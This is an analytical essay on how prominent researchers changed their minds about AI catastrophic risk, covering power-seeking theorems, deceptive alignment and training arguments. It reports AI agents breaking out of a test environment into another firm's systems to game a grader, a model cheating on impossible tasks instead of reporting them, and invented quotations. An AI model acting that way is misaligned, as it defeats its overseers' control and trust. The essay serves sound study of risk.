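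Part of his explanation is that they can share what they learn. A neural network stores its knowledge in *weights*, numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one network, with the same weights, and trains each on different documents. For each copy, the computer works out how the weights should change to predict that copy's documents better. It then averages the 1,000 sets of changes and applies the average to every copy. Each copy has learned from all the documents, although it processed only a thousandth of them.

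People can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because no two brains have the same connections. A teacher has to use words, and speech carries only about 39 bits a second, a figure Bengio cites in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, his 2023 account of changing his mind. Dictating new values for a trillion weights at that rate, with 16 bits for each weight, would take about 13,000 years. This comparison somewhat understates how well people teach and learn, because a short sentence can teach a great deal to a listener who already knows the subject, and children learn words from far fewer examples than networks need.

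If Hinton is right, a machine that learned as well as a human would soon surpass humans, because thousands of copies could pool their experience. That is a reason to expect AI far more capable than people, but not to expect that it would work against them. For the second claim, Hinton relies on his old point about control and on an argument about subgoals. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that an AI's main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give it, and that in pursuing a goal it could come to want people out of the way. Bostrom had made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* before Hinton changed his mind.

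#### What his numbers mean

Hinton first put the chance of catastrophe at about 10% in 2023. He raised his estimate to 10–20% in December 2024, saying AI was advancing much faster than he had expected (The Guardian, *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*, 2024).

Hinton's 10–20% range partly reflects other people's opinions. When he gave his figure of more than 50%, in a 2024 remark quoted in part on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, he added that he doesn't usually say so because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10–20% takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows. LeCun, who once worked in his laboratory, is presumably one of those people, so averaging Hinton's public figure with LeCun's near-zero probably counts LeCun twice.

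In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's 10–20% figure had no basis in science or research. In a Guardian interview, which 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports in Chinese, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He pointed out that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. This is a sensible defence of using numbers, but it also means that he chose his figures to convey seriousness, not to report posterior odds that an observer could use in a calculation.

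His latest warnings are about smaller disasters. According to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026), he thinks AI's equivalent of the Chernobyl accident could come in 2026 or 2027, perhaps as a worldwide blackout or a hack that stops payments for a week. He expects humanity to recover and hopes it would bring world leaders to their senses. He does not consider himself a "doomer" and still thinks AI could give people a bright future.

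### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio's essay is the most detailed account any of these people has given. It is useful because he first encountered the argument for the danger claim four years before he acted on it.

Bengio began research in 1986 and for most of his career did not think about harmful uses, because his results seemed so far from human abilities. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell argues that a machine pursuing a goal that doesn't quite match what people want would have reason to prevent them from correcting it. Bengio says he understood this intellectually but still believed that AI research was good for science and society, and thought the existential concerns would become relevant only in the distant future. A public exchange on Facebook that October supports his account. LeCun was dismissing Russell's argument,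 and Bengio asked him to respond to it.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. He had spent years studying what psychologists call system 2, slow and deliberate reasoning, and had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked some ingredients for it. GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better than ChatGPT, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed nothing fundamental and had mostly added computing power and data. He was also working on a method that might close the remaining gap. He had expected human-level AI to take decades to centuries, but now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

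He read more about AI safety only after that, and he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also decided that people could cheaply turn an innocuous language model to malicious ends, and he signed the open letter that called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. His timeline changed first, and his views on danger and policy followed. By his own account he had been "looking the other way", so he had been inattentive to the claim that AI is dangerous more than opposed to it.

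Bengio also explains why he looked away. Researchers want to see themselves as good people doing something useful, and he had built his identity around that idea. Considering that one's life's work may be greatly destructive is painful, so people brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. If this is accurate, he reached his conclusion despite a strong wish to avoid it, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation. But feelings can also bias people toward concern. He writes about his love for his 20-month-old grandchild, who is very much on his mind, and he grants that cognitive biases are probably still affecting his reasoning.

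Bengio suggests that part of his disagreement with colleagues is about what it means to be cautious. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought the conservative response to a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare. They could have agreed on the 10% and still disagreed about how to respond. Similarly, a researcher might accept Bengio's estimates but refuse to sign a letter until the evidence was better.

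In July 2023 he told Australia's ABC that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. Since then he has worked on a design he calls Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely claims are to be true without having goals of its own. It could help researchers and also block dangerous actions by other AI systems. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. He told Fortune in January 2026 that this work had made him much more optimistic. He had become more confident in a remedy, but he did not give a new estimate of the risk. His warning to Canadian legislators came two months later.

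### Douglas Hofstadter

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist best known for the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had a theory about minds that he might have to give up if he changed his view of AI. He believed that thought depends on loops in which a mind represents and refers back to itself, and he considered computers very far from achieving this. In June 2022 he wrote in the Economist about asking absurd questions of GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. When he asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, it gave him a date. He concluded that the system was unaware of its own lack of understanding.

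A year later, in a podcast interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse humanity. He found it especially hard to accept that language models produce each word by sending signals through a network in only one direction. He would never have expected deep thinking from a system without loops.

Hofstadter's case adds to Hinton's because he had stated a reason to expect language models to fail, and they did not fail in the way he expected. However, the failed prediction was about what machines could do. He feared that AI would overtake people and become incomprehensible to them, which could happen without AI harming anyone. He had also been frightened before. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), his former student Melanie Mitchell recalls him telling engineers at Google in 2014 that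 he was terrified. He worried then that a few shallow tricks might reproduce human creativity, and that people would turn out to be less profound than he had believed.

### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky

Chatbots can't explain two older changes of mind. The first was that of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. In May 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation working to make future AI safe. He did not call the danger imaginary. One of his objections was that an AI built to the institute's own "friendly" design would be extraordinarily dangerous, because a small mistake in its goals could be disastrous.

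His best-known objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. He distinguished an *agent*, which acts on the world to achieve a goal, from a *tool*, which works out an answer and leaves the decision to a person. Google Maps, for example, finds a good route and displays it, but doesn't steer the car. Karnofsky thought advanced AI would probably develop as a tool too, and that people could then use such tools to deal with any remaining dangers. Bengio's Scientist AI has much in common with this idea.

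Karnofsky described his change of mind in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He had taken the lack of concern among AI specialists as a sign that they had good answers to the arguments for concern and hadn't bothered to publish them. He and his colleagues looked for those answers in conversations with researchers and at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, but did not find them. In another essay in 2016, he gave at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world on the scale of the industrial revolution within 20 years. He made AI risk a priority for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation he ran.

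Karnofsky's case is valuable because he wrote down specific objections and changed his mind by investigating the question, years before any product made the subject popular. He learned mostly about other people's reasons. If the specialists had no good reply, their calm was weak evidence against the danger. But few of them had thought about the subject for long, so the lack of a reply was also only weak evidence for it. Karnofsky's social circle changed at about the same time. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that Christiano and Dario Amodei, who advised it on AI, lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Their arguments may have been excellent, but an outsider can't easily separate the effect of those arguments from the effect of the social ties.

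Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, always thought superintelligence was possible but changed his mind about whether it was dangerous. As a young man he wanted to build it as quickly as he could, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was morally right and then do it. In essays from 2008 he recalled how he lost this belief. He had begun to consider, at first only as a precaution, what such a machine would do if there were no moral truth for it to find. He gradually saw that intelligence could serve any goal, and that nothing in nature would have stopped him from building something that killed everyone. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

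Yudkowsky's reversal shows that a conceptual argument can change someone's mind without new laboratory results, even when it goes against the purpose for which he founded his institute. But few sceptics today rely on his original idea that a clever machine will be good because it is clever, so his reason for abandoning it may not give them anything to reconsider. He was also extremely confident both before and after the change, and an outsider might reasonably take it as evidence against his first view without sharing his confidence in the second.

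### The warnings of Christiano and Gates in 2026

Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and said the industry was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

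Christiano gave two reasons. The first is that AI may soon be able to do all AI research. OpenAI had predicted this within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. Automated researchers could then improve AI, and each improvement would produce more and better automated researchers. If that feedback is strong enough to overcome shortages of computing power, he thought six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous nine years or so. His second reason is that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. In theory, such training could lead an agent to undermine human control and hide the evidence, and recent incidents had persuaded him that the problem was not just theoretical.

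Christiano was already concerned in 2023, when he put the chance of a spoiled future after the arrival of powerful AI at 46%, so he isn't a former opponent. But his timeline seems to have shortened. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that year, he gave about a 15% chance that AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure enclosing a star, by 2030. If only AI of roughly that power could cause the catastrophe, the two figures implied a risk of at most 7% by 2030. His new estimate, which runs to September 2029, is about twice as high.

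Readers of Christiano's statement argued about how optimistic he had been. One remembered him and Yudkowsky as the two leading thinkers in AI safety, with Christiano considering the problem relatively manageable. Others replied that he had been an optimist only by comparison, and somebody found an old post in which he was "extremely unhappy" about a significant risk of trouble. Readers also disagreed about his new board position. One critic thought it committed him to staying quiet about the company's failings. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he says only that alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, remains a difficult technical problem. His statement is much blunter, which suggests that the appointment had not silenced him, though it may have softened his wording.

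Bill Gates had warned about superintelligence long before his essay of August 2026. In January 2015 he told Reddit users that he was concerned about it, although he expected machines to spend a few decades doing useful work first. He also said that he didn't understand why some people were unconcerned, as Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) records. In July 2023, however, Fortune (2023) described him as dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity. He looks like a convert only if the comparison starts there, because he had been worried in 2015 and then became calmer for a while before worrying again.

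Gates's explanation in 2026 was again mostly about time. He told GeekWire that he used to think of losing control of AI as something to worry about "many years from now", but no longer did. Recent progress had far surpassed his expectations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He also objected that AI companies had long said they would stop and think when they reached certain points, such as AI that made bioweapons easier to build, and were now passing those points without stopping. Gates had heard Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, say on a podcast that advanced models could end up working against their creators. He was evidently impressed that an expert would say so, which means his alarm came partly from Greenblatt.

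Loss of control is only one of the subjects Gates covers in *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*. He opens with inequality and lost jobs, and his proposals include a tax on AI and robots and a class of work reserved for humans. He would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide but does not expect to see one. This is consistent with what he told Reuters in 2023, that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem.

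He told GeekWire that nearly everyone he knows who runs an AI company is privately worried, and that people inside these companies who mention the downsides are told they are hurting public relations. This is second-hand, but if it is true, some people who appear to have changed sides have only changed what they will say publicly. The pressure against speaking may have weakened in the late summer of 2026. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a July petition calling for a way to slow development, and that Christiano's warning came in the same week as a much-publicised resignation from Anthropic.

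### Which claims moved

| Person | Earlier position | What prompted the change | Later position | Claims that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Before about 2001: superintelligence will be good, so build it quickly | Thinking through whether intelligence guarantees good goals | Superintelligence built by current methods would kill everyone | Danger, policy |
| Karnofsky | 2012: AI will probably develop as a safe tool | Finding no good rebuttal among specialists | 2016: a leading priority for donors | Timeline, policy, danger in part |
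| Hinton | 2015: AI no sooner than 2070; control doubtful | Language models; digital systems can share what they learn | Since 2023: AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years | Timeline, policy |
| Bengio | 2019: existential risk real but distant | ChatGPT and GPT-4, then reading about AI safety | 2023: 5 to 20 years; nobody can make AI agents controllable | Timeline, then danger and policy |
| Hofstadter | 2022: language models have no understanding | Their later abilities, without the loops his theory required | 2023: AI may soon eclipse humanity | Timeline |
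| Gates | 2015: concerned, but decades away | Fast progress; companies passing their own warning points | 2026: loss of control may be near | Timeline, perhaps policy |
| Christiano | 2023: 46% chance of a spoiled future after powerful AI | Prospect of automated AI research; incidents with agents | 2026: 15% risk within three years | Timeline |

Six of the seven people changed their minds about the timeline, and only Yudkowsky clearly went from rejecting the danger claim to accepting it. Someone who already expects powerful AI within 20 years would learn little about its dangers from hearing that Hinton or Hofstadter now expects it too. One such change of mind therefore can't be equally strong evidence for an outsider who doubts the timeline and one who doubts the danger, though how strong it should be for each is a separate calculation.

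The cases also overlap. Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter all reacted to the same few language models within about a year, and Bengio credits Hinton's May 2023 talk in Cambridge with explaining why human-level AI would quickly become superhuman. Karnofsky first criticised Yudkowsky's institute and took advice from Christiano. The seven cases therefore rest on perhaps three separate bodies of evidence: the abilities of language models, the recent behaviour of AI agents, and an argument about goals that is more than twenty years old.

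### Why LeCun and Ng did not move

LeCun saw the same language models as Hinton and Bengio, but in 2023 he replied to Hinton that he completely disagreed with the idea that machines would dominate humans simply because they were smarter (AI Business, *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*). He expected AI to bring a new renaissance. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had set out the reasoning in a 2019 essay for Scientific American, arguing that people seek to dominate one another because evolution made them social animals that compete for rank, and that a machine would have no such drive unless somebody built it in.

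Russell answered, in the Facebook exchange that Bengio joined, that no such drive is necessary. Even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off. LeCun replied that anyone who gave a powerful machine an open-ended goal without adding safeguards would have to be unbelievably stupid. Their disagreement is therefore about whether engineers can write safeguards that work, and whether every company will use them. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of the restricted environment where the company was testing them and into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. This is a reason to doubt the safeguards of that time, but it isn't evidence against LeCun's claim that engineers could build a different kind of AI with better ones.

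His position therefore differs from that of the researchers in the New Yorker's profile, who mostly thought AI was too far off to discuss. Faster progress alone would not change his mind.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, first objected that the danger was too distant to worry about. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. After 2023 he focused more on criticizing the arguments for concern. He had asked worried colleagues exactly how AI could cause extinction, and found their answers vague and impossible to disprove. He also told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were encouraging the fear because strict regulation would protect them from open-source competitors.

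That December Ng gave GPT-4 access to a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and reported that he could not get it to kill anyone. The result was reassuring about one model under simple instructions. Supporters of the danger claim would have predicted it too, because the claim is about far more capable systems, which might also notice that they were being tested.

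Ng had discussed catastrophic risk with Hinton in June 2023, and they published two points of agreement: that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had on climate change, and that current AI models understand the world. Hofstadter had denied the second point only a year earlier and was shaken when he had to reconsider it, whereas Ng accepted it without becoming more worried.

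## Who became less worried, and on what grounds?

Hinton's alarm made headlines around the world, but most people who became less worried about AI explained why in long posts on specialist forums, often without having stated a probability beforehand. Lifelong optimists can also be mistaken for converts. LeCun and Ng, for example, never accepted the danger claim, so they did not change their minds. Counting anyone else as a convert requires knowing what they said earlier, what changed, and which claim it was about, just as it does for people who became alarmed.

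### Alex Turner and the power-seeking theorems

Alex Turner, who writes online as turntrout, made one of the best-known mathematical arguments for concern and later criticized how people used it. Turner wanted to know why smart agents would tend to usurp their creators.

His answer starts from a choice roughly like this one. An agent faces two doors. The left door leads to a single room, where it must stay. The right door leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the agent may pick any one. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so we assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four rooms at random. Three of the four rooms are behind the right door, so an agent that always picks the most valuable room will go right for three quarters of its possible goals. Being shut down is like taking the left door because it leaves only one outcome, while staying on and gathering resources is like taking the right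 door. In 2021 Turner and his colleagues proved general versions of this result.

Those theorems covered only agents that act perfectly on their goals, which no real system does. Turner then showed that perfection was unnecessary. An agent that picks at random between the two most valuable rooms still turns right three times in four, averaged over possible goals. The result depends on *retargetability*, which means roughly that changing the agent's goal can redirect it to different outcomes. He thought these results hinted at which kinds of AI would be dangerous by default.

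Alex Turner later decided that his earlier theorems had misled people. On the turntrout site he calls their focus on optimal behaviour "misleading as an alignment frame". He also returned to an old forum exchange and conceded that a fellow researcher had been right to object to this focus, and that ignoring the objection was a serious error that had made his work much less useful. A result about most possible goals need not hold for the goals that training will produce, because training does not choose goals at random.

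In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) extended the criticism to other people's work. He argued that early books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* were mistaken about reward, the score used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The score determines how training adjusts a network's weights, but it doesn't follow that the trained network has the goal of getting a high score, or any particular goal.

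Turner still thinks that his work on retargetability may apply to realistic agents, and he recommends it for explaining power-seeking to other researchers. He lost confidence in some arguments for the danger claim but did not adopt the opposite claim. His criticism is credible partly because he was attacking the use of his own best-known result. The philosopher David Thorstad, who had no such result at stake, is a long-standing critic of high estimates of existential risk. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) raises five challenges to the theorems.

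### Belrose, Pope and the founders of Mechanize

Quintin Pope was already fairly optimistic when he became known for his views on AI risk. In 2023 he published a point-by-point reply to a podcast on which Yudkowsky had said AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Pope described himself as an alignment insider and put the chance of doom at around 5%. Late that year, he and Nora Belrose argued in the essay "AI is easy to control" that the chance of an AI takeover was about 1%.

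If both figures measured the same thing, Pope's odds fell by a factor of five within a year, but "doom" can include disasters other than a takeover. One reader of the essay said that his estimate had fallen from about 10% to under 5%, then a year later gave a figure of about 20%. He explained that his views had hardly changed, but the earlier figure had mostly meant extinction, while the later one included outcomes such as permanent totalitarian rule.

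Belrose had worked at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, which suggests that she took the danger seriously but doesn't show how likely she thought it was. Without a high earlier estimate from either of them, an outsider can weigh their arguments but can't count either person as having become less worried.

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, before founding Mechanize in 2025. The company builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents and hopes eventually to automate all work. In a rebuttal of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the three accepted that safety research was necessary but said they expected it to succeed. They complained that the case for doom had no standard version, and that its predictions were about future superintelligence and could not be tested on earlier systems.

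Barnett comes closest to being a convert. He says he became heavily involved in alignment discussions in 2019 on LessWrong, the forum where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared. He now thinks people have forgotten, or sometimes deliberately played down, what participants assumed about the problem then. In 2022 he and Besiroglu offered to bet against people who expected human-level AI soon, and in 2025 Besiroglu and Erdil were still arguing that it was probably decades away. Those positions concern the timeline claim and don't establish that Besiroglu or Erdil ever accepted the danger claim. Working at Epoch doesn't establish it either. All three now have a commercial interest in rapid automation, so an outsider would expect them to sound optimistic whether or not optimism is justified.

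### The optimists of late 2025

In November 2025 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he had first written for his colleagues. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, wrote a long reply thanking Anthropic for its work and suggesting that other safety researchers do something else. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes that part of the reply under his name and reports that he left his safety job that December, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

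Garriga-Alonso had set out his reasons in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* He was "fairly convinced" that AI systems were coming to do what their developers intended, and he wanted to turn to problems such as factory farming and the welfare of digital minds. He pointed out that people who work on a problem have an incentive to exaggerate it. His own conclusion removed the reason for his job, so self-interest is a poor explanation for why he reached it.

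The clearest numerical change came from David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. According to Transformer, in January 2026 he cut his probability of human extinction caused by AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. That implies a Bayes factor between about 1/8 and 1/19. Dalrymple found current models better aligned than he had expected, and he was hopeful about using AI to supervise AI. He changed his position on the danger claim, but not necessarily on the policy claim, because even a 5% chance of extinction would justify great caution.

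### The arguments and the replies

#### Language models learn human values from text

When Bengio, Russell and LeCun debated the danger from AI in 2019, the most impressive systems learned by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. It was hard to see how anyone would teach such a system what people care about.

Language models begin by learning to predict vast amounts of human writing. To predict how a character will react to a broken promise, a network has to learn something about promises and why they matter. Developers can then train the model to act on a concept it has already learned, such as kindness, without having to define it. Anthropic does roughly this when it trains its Claude models on a written set of principles. John Wentworth described an early version of the idea in *Alignment By Default* (2020), but gave it about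 a 10% chance of working. The network would first have to learn human values, and further training would then have to make it pursue them.

The usual reply is that a system can understand values without caring about them, as a good con artist does. According to a critic of *Alignment is not that hard*, the worried side never relied on AI misunderstanding people, and assumed that a superhuman AI would understand human morality better than humans do. Barnett remembers 2019 differently. If some people did expect machines to misunderstand their instructions, language models have proved them wrong. But Wentworth's second step remains, and testing what a model knows cannot establish it.

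#### Training differs from evolution

Yudkowsky often compares training to evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet it produced people who want sex and ice cream for their own sake and who use contraception. Training an AI to behave well could similarly produce one with different goals, and the difference might appear only when circumstances change.

Pope answers that evolution was a much harder way to shape values than AI training is. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them want it. It could also change only the genes that build a brain, not what the brain then learned. AI training changes the network directly, and the network already has concepts of what people want. If an AI develops an equivalent of the taste for ice cream, its developers can notice and train it away. Pope and Belrose thought a better comparison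 was the way a brain's reward system shapes a person over a lifetime, which is also more encouraging because most people come to care about others.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it resembled the brain, replied to Belrose and Pope's essay in December 2023. He thinks the part of the human reward system behind compassion and following norms might amount to a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are. Engineers can't copy that system, so its success in humans is little comfort to them. Belrose and Pope also stressed that developers can inspect and alter every weight in a network. Byrnes answered that it could take decades of work to find a satisfying explanation of why a language model produced one answer instead of another.

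He had two broader objections. First, a safe method prevents disaster only if everyone who can build powerful AI uses it, and some people will be careless or malicious. Second, the essay should no longer reassure readers if developers build future systems using methods very different from those used for current language models. I think the second objection is the best because it accepts most of what Belrose and Pope said about existing models.

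#### Counting goals does not predict training

Some people argue that AI would probably deceive its developers because far more goals lead to deception than don't. An AI with almost any goal would behave well during training so that it could pursue that goal later, and its developers intended only a few of those goals. So if an AI behaves well in training, the argument goes, it probably has one of the many others.

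Belrose and Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn at all. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and now sees 1,000 new photographs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them, and only one is completely correct. If training chose among the possible labellings at random, the network would get about half the photographs wrong. Real networks get most of them right because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

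This is a good objection, and it is close to what Turner came to think about his theorems. But it only removes a reason for pessimism. Nobody has shown that training favours the intended goals as reliably as it favours the correct labels, and *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes, without a counting argument, how training could instead produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards in familiar situations but lead to catastrophe in new ones.

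#### Present models do not behave like single-minded optimisers

Garriga-Alonso thought AI systems were like the world's smartest 12-year-old, very nice and somewhat naive. In one experiment by Apollo Research, a model playing a stock trader made an illegal trade under pressure from its managers. He thought the managers were hinting at what they wanted and the model was trying to please them. The rate of this behaviour fell to almost 0% when instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to almost 100% when they strongly encouraged it. In another study, Cundy and Gleave trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and the share of lies fell from 25% to 5%.

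One reader of *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when told to report the problem instead. Another had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long document and got invented ones that looked exactly like what he wanted. Garriga-Alonso tried the same document, found that the model could not read it and had not said so, and called this "a bit of an update".

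Both sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Hubinger also considers most current models pretty well aligned. He thinks it would be a close choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want after much learning and reflection and what an average human would want. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that the rate at which its models turned against their users in one kind of test dropped to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. But he says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what these models produce.

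How much anyone should have learned from good behaviour depends on how likely they thought it was if the danger was real. In *genericmodel's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum writer was puzzled that people familiar with AI safety had become optimistic. The writer thought it was already obvious that training on human feedback would work, or seem to work, for a long time, and that the danger would come later. If so, good behaviour at this stage was about equally likely whether or not the danger was real, and the Bayes factor is close to 1. For good behaviour alone to justify even the smallest change in Dalrymple's range, he must have thought it had at most about a one in eight chance of appearing at this stage if the danger was real. Someone who never expected early models to misbehave would not have made that assumption, and so has no reason to change their estimate as he did.

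*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* gives a smaller reason for hope. Many people at Yudkowsky's institute doubted that AI could transform the economy without also having dangerous abilities. Language models suggest that fairly unintelligent systems could transform the economy first and perhaps help with safety research. But the author adds that this reason weakens as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

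#### What long training on outcomes might add

Hubinger worries most about training that rewards agents for results on long projects. Companies will use it because they want agents that can complete projects lasting weeks or months. Money, influence and freedom from interference help with almost any long project, so the training may strengthen a tendency to seek them. An agent that acquires long-term goals of its own has a reason to behave well until its developers deploy it, because otherwise they might change those goals. Once it is only pretending to behave well, rewarding good results no longer corrects its goals.

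This replaces the count of possible goals with a claim about what training selects. Garriga-Alonso objected that these agents start from a human-like base, and that developers can watch their internal activity and written reasoning as well as their results. Hubinger was unsure how much the reasoning would reveal. An AI that wanted to sabotage safety research might only need to flip the sign of a number in an experiment, which takes little reasoning. Detecting bad goals also doesn't remove them, and a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it.

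Garriga-Alonso's larger hope is that each generation of AI will help align the next, as long as each is only slightly smarter than the one before. Hubinger agreed that this is the main plan and that it has a reasonable chance, but he fears that a misaligned model could pass its goals on to its successor without seizing power itself. He also expected the gaps between generations to grow. A researcher who had worked on Epoch's index of AI capabilities disagreed, because scores on that index rise roughly in a straight line. The disagreement is partly about units. If successive models can handle tasks that take a person one, two, four and eight hours, the gap grows in hours but stays at one doubling. Neither unit measures how much harder each new model will be to supervise.

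Even Hubinger gives each of his scenarios less than a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. He and Garriga-Alonso agree about present models but disagree about whether more training of a particular kind will change them.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 gave both sides new evidence on that question. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that its agents, running with reduced safeguards during a cybersecurity test, acted in ways "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", including by communicating through unauthorised channels. The incident was investigated by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they found that the break-in was part of a much larger effort by the agents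 to work out how an automated grader would judge them.

A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that the test's tasks had several workable solutions, but the grader accepted only the intended one. Agents under pressure to score well could therefore benefit from finding out which solution the grader accepted.

This is closer to Hubinger's prediction than to Garriga-Alonso's. The agents pursued a measured result at the expense of what their developers wanted, and got around controls to do so. Garriga-Alonso had written that such cheating was diminishing with each release. He had also thought that data-centre security was not a real problem, because companies could isolate their software with existing tools. OpenAI's isolation failed, although the company may not have used the tools he had in mind.

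The incident also weakens the complaint by Mechanize's founders that the worried side predicts nothing about earlier systems. *Monday AI Radar #22* reported months beforehand that Ryan Greenblatt had warned, in general terms, that a pattern of everyday misalignment in current models could become catastrophic if nobody fixed it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* treats the break-in as a foreseeable case of a misaligned AI going rogue.

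Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who worries about misalignment, warned his own side against claiming too much. He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training. If so, their behaviour can't show that such training fails, though he added that trained models often cheat too. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, blames the surrounding systems more than the models' alignment. The agents also appeared to be trying only to do well in a test, and nothing in the investigators' finding about the grader suggests a long-term plan to take power. The incident is good evidence that training on results can produce harmful shortcuts, but much weaker evidence that it produces lasting goals of the kind Hubinger fears.

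Turner, Belrose, Barnett and Garriga-Alonso do not seem to have said publicly whether the incident changed their minds, and it is unclear whether Pope, Besiroglu or Erdil have. The nearest thing to a retraction is an undated edit to Garriga-Alonso's essay, in place by September 2026, in which he calls his footnote's defense of insider trading "naive, perhaps like the rest of the post". He does not mention the break-in, so this may be a real change of mind or only a self-deprecating aside.

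Less prominent people did report becoming more worried that summer. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal* describes no longer trusting, after reading the investigators' report, that OpenAI's alignment teams were careful and well-intentioned. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* updates an estimate of 3.38% from a year earlier. New answers to some of the 11 questions behind the calculation were only one of two reasons for the increase, so the incident is unlikely to account for all of it. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to a statement quoted by thezvi.

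### Arguments about alignment and surprise at capabilities

| Person | Earlier position | What prompted the change | Later position | Claims that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | 2021: most goals make it optimal to seek power | Doubts that the theorems describe trained systems | 2024: many arguments for existential risk are wrong | Danger, in part |
| Pope | 2023: doom around 5% | No clear trigger | Late 2023: takeover about 1% | Unclear |
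| Belrose | Worked at a safety organisation | No clear trigger | Late 2023: takeover about 1% | Unclear |
| Barnett | 2019: active in alignment discussions | Old assumptions about alignment looked wrong | 2025: expects safety work to succeed | Danger, probably |
| Besiroglu and Erdil | Human-level AI probably decades away | No documented change | 2025: expect safety work to succeed | None documented |
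| Garriga-Alonso | Worked at safety organisations | Models behaved better than he expected | 2025: present tools will probably suffice | Danger |
| Dalrymple | 40–50% chance of extinction | Models better aligned than expected; AI can help supervise AI | January 2026: 5–8% | Danger |

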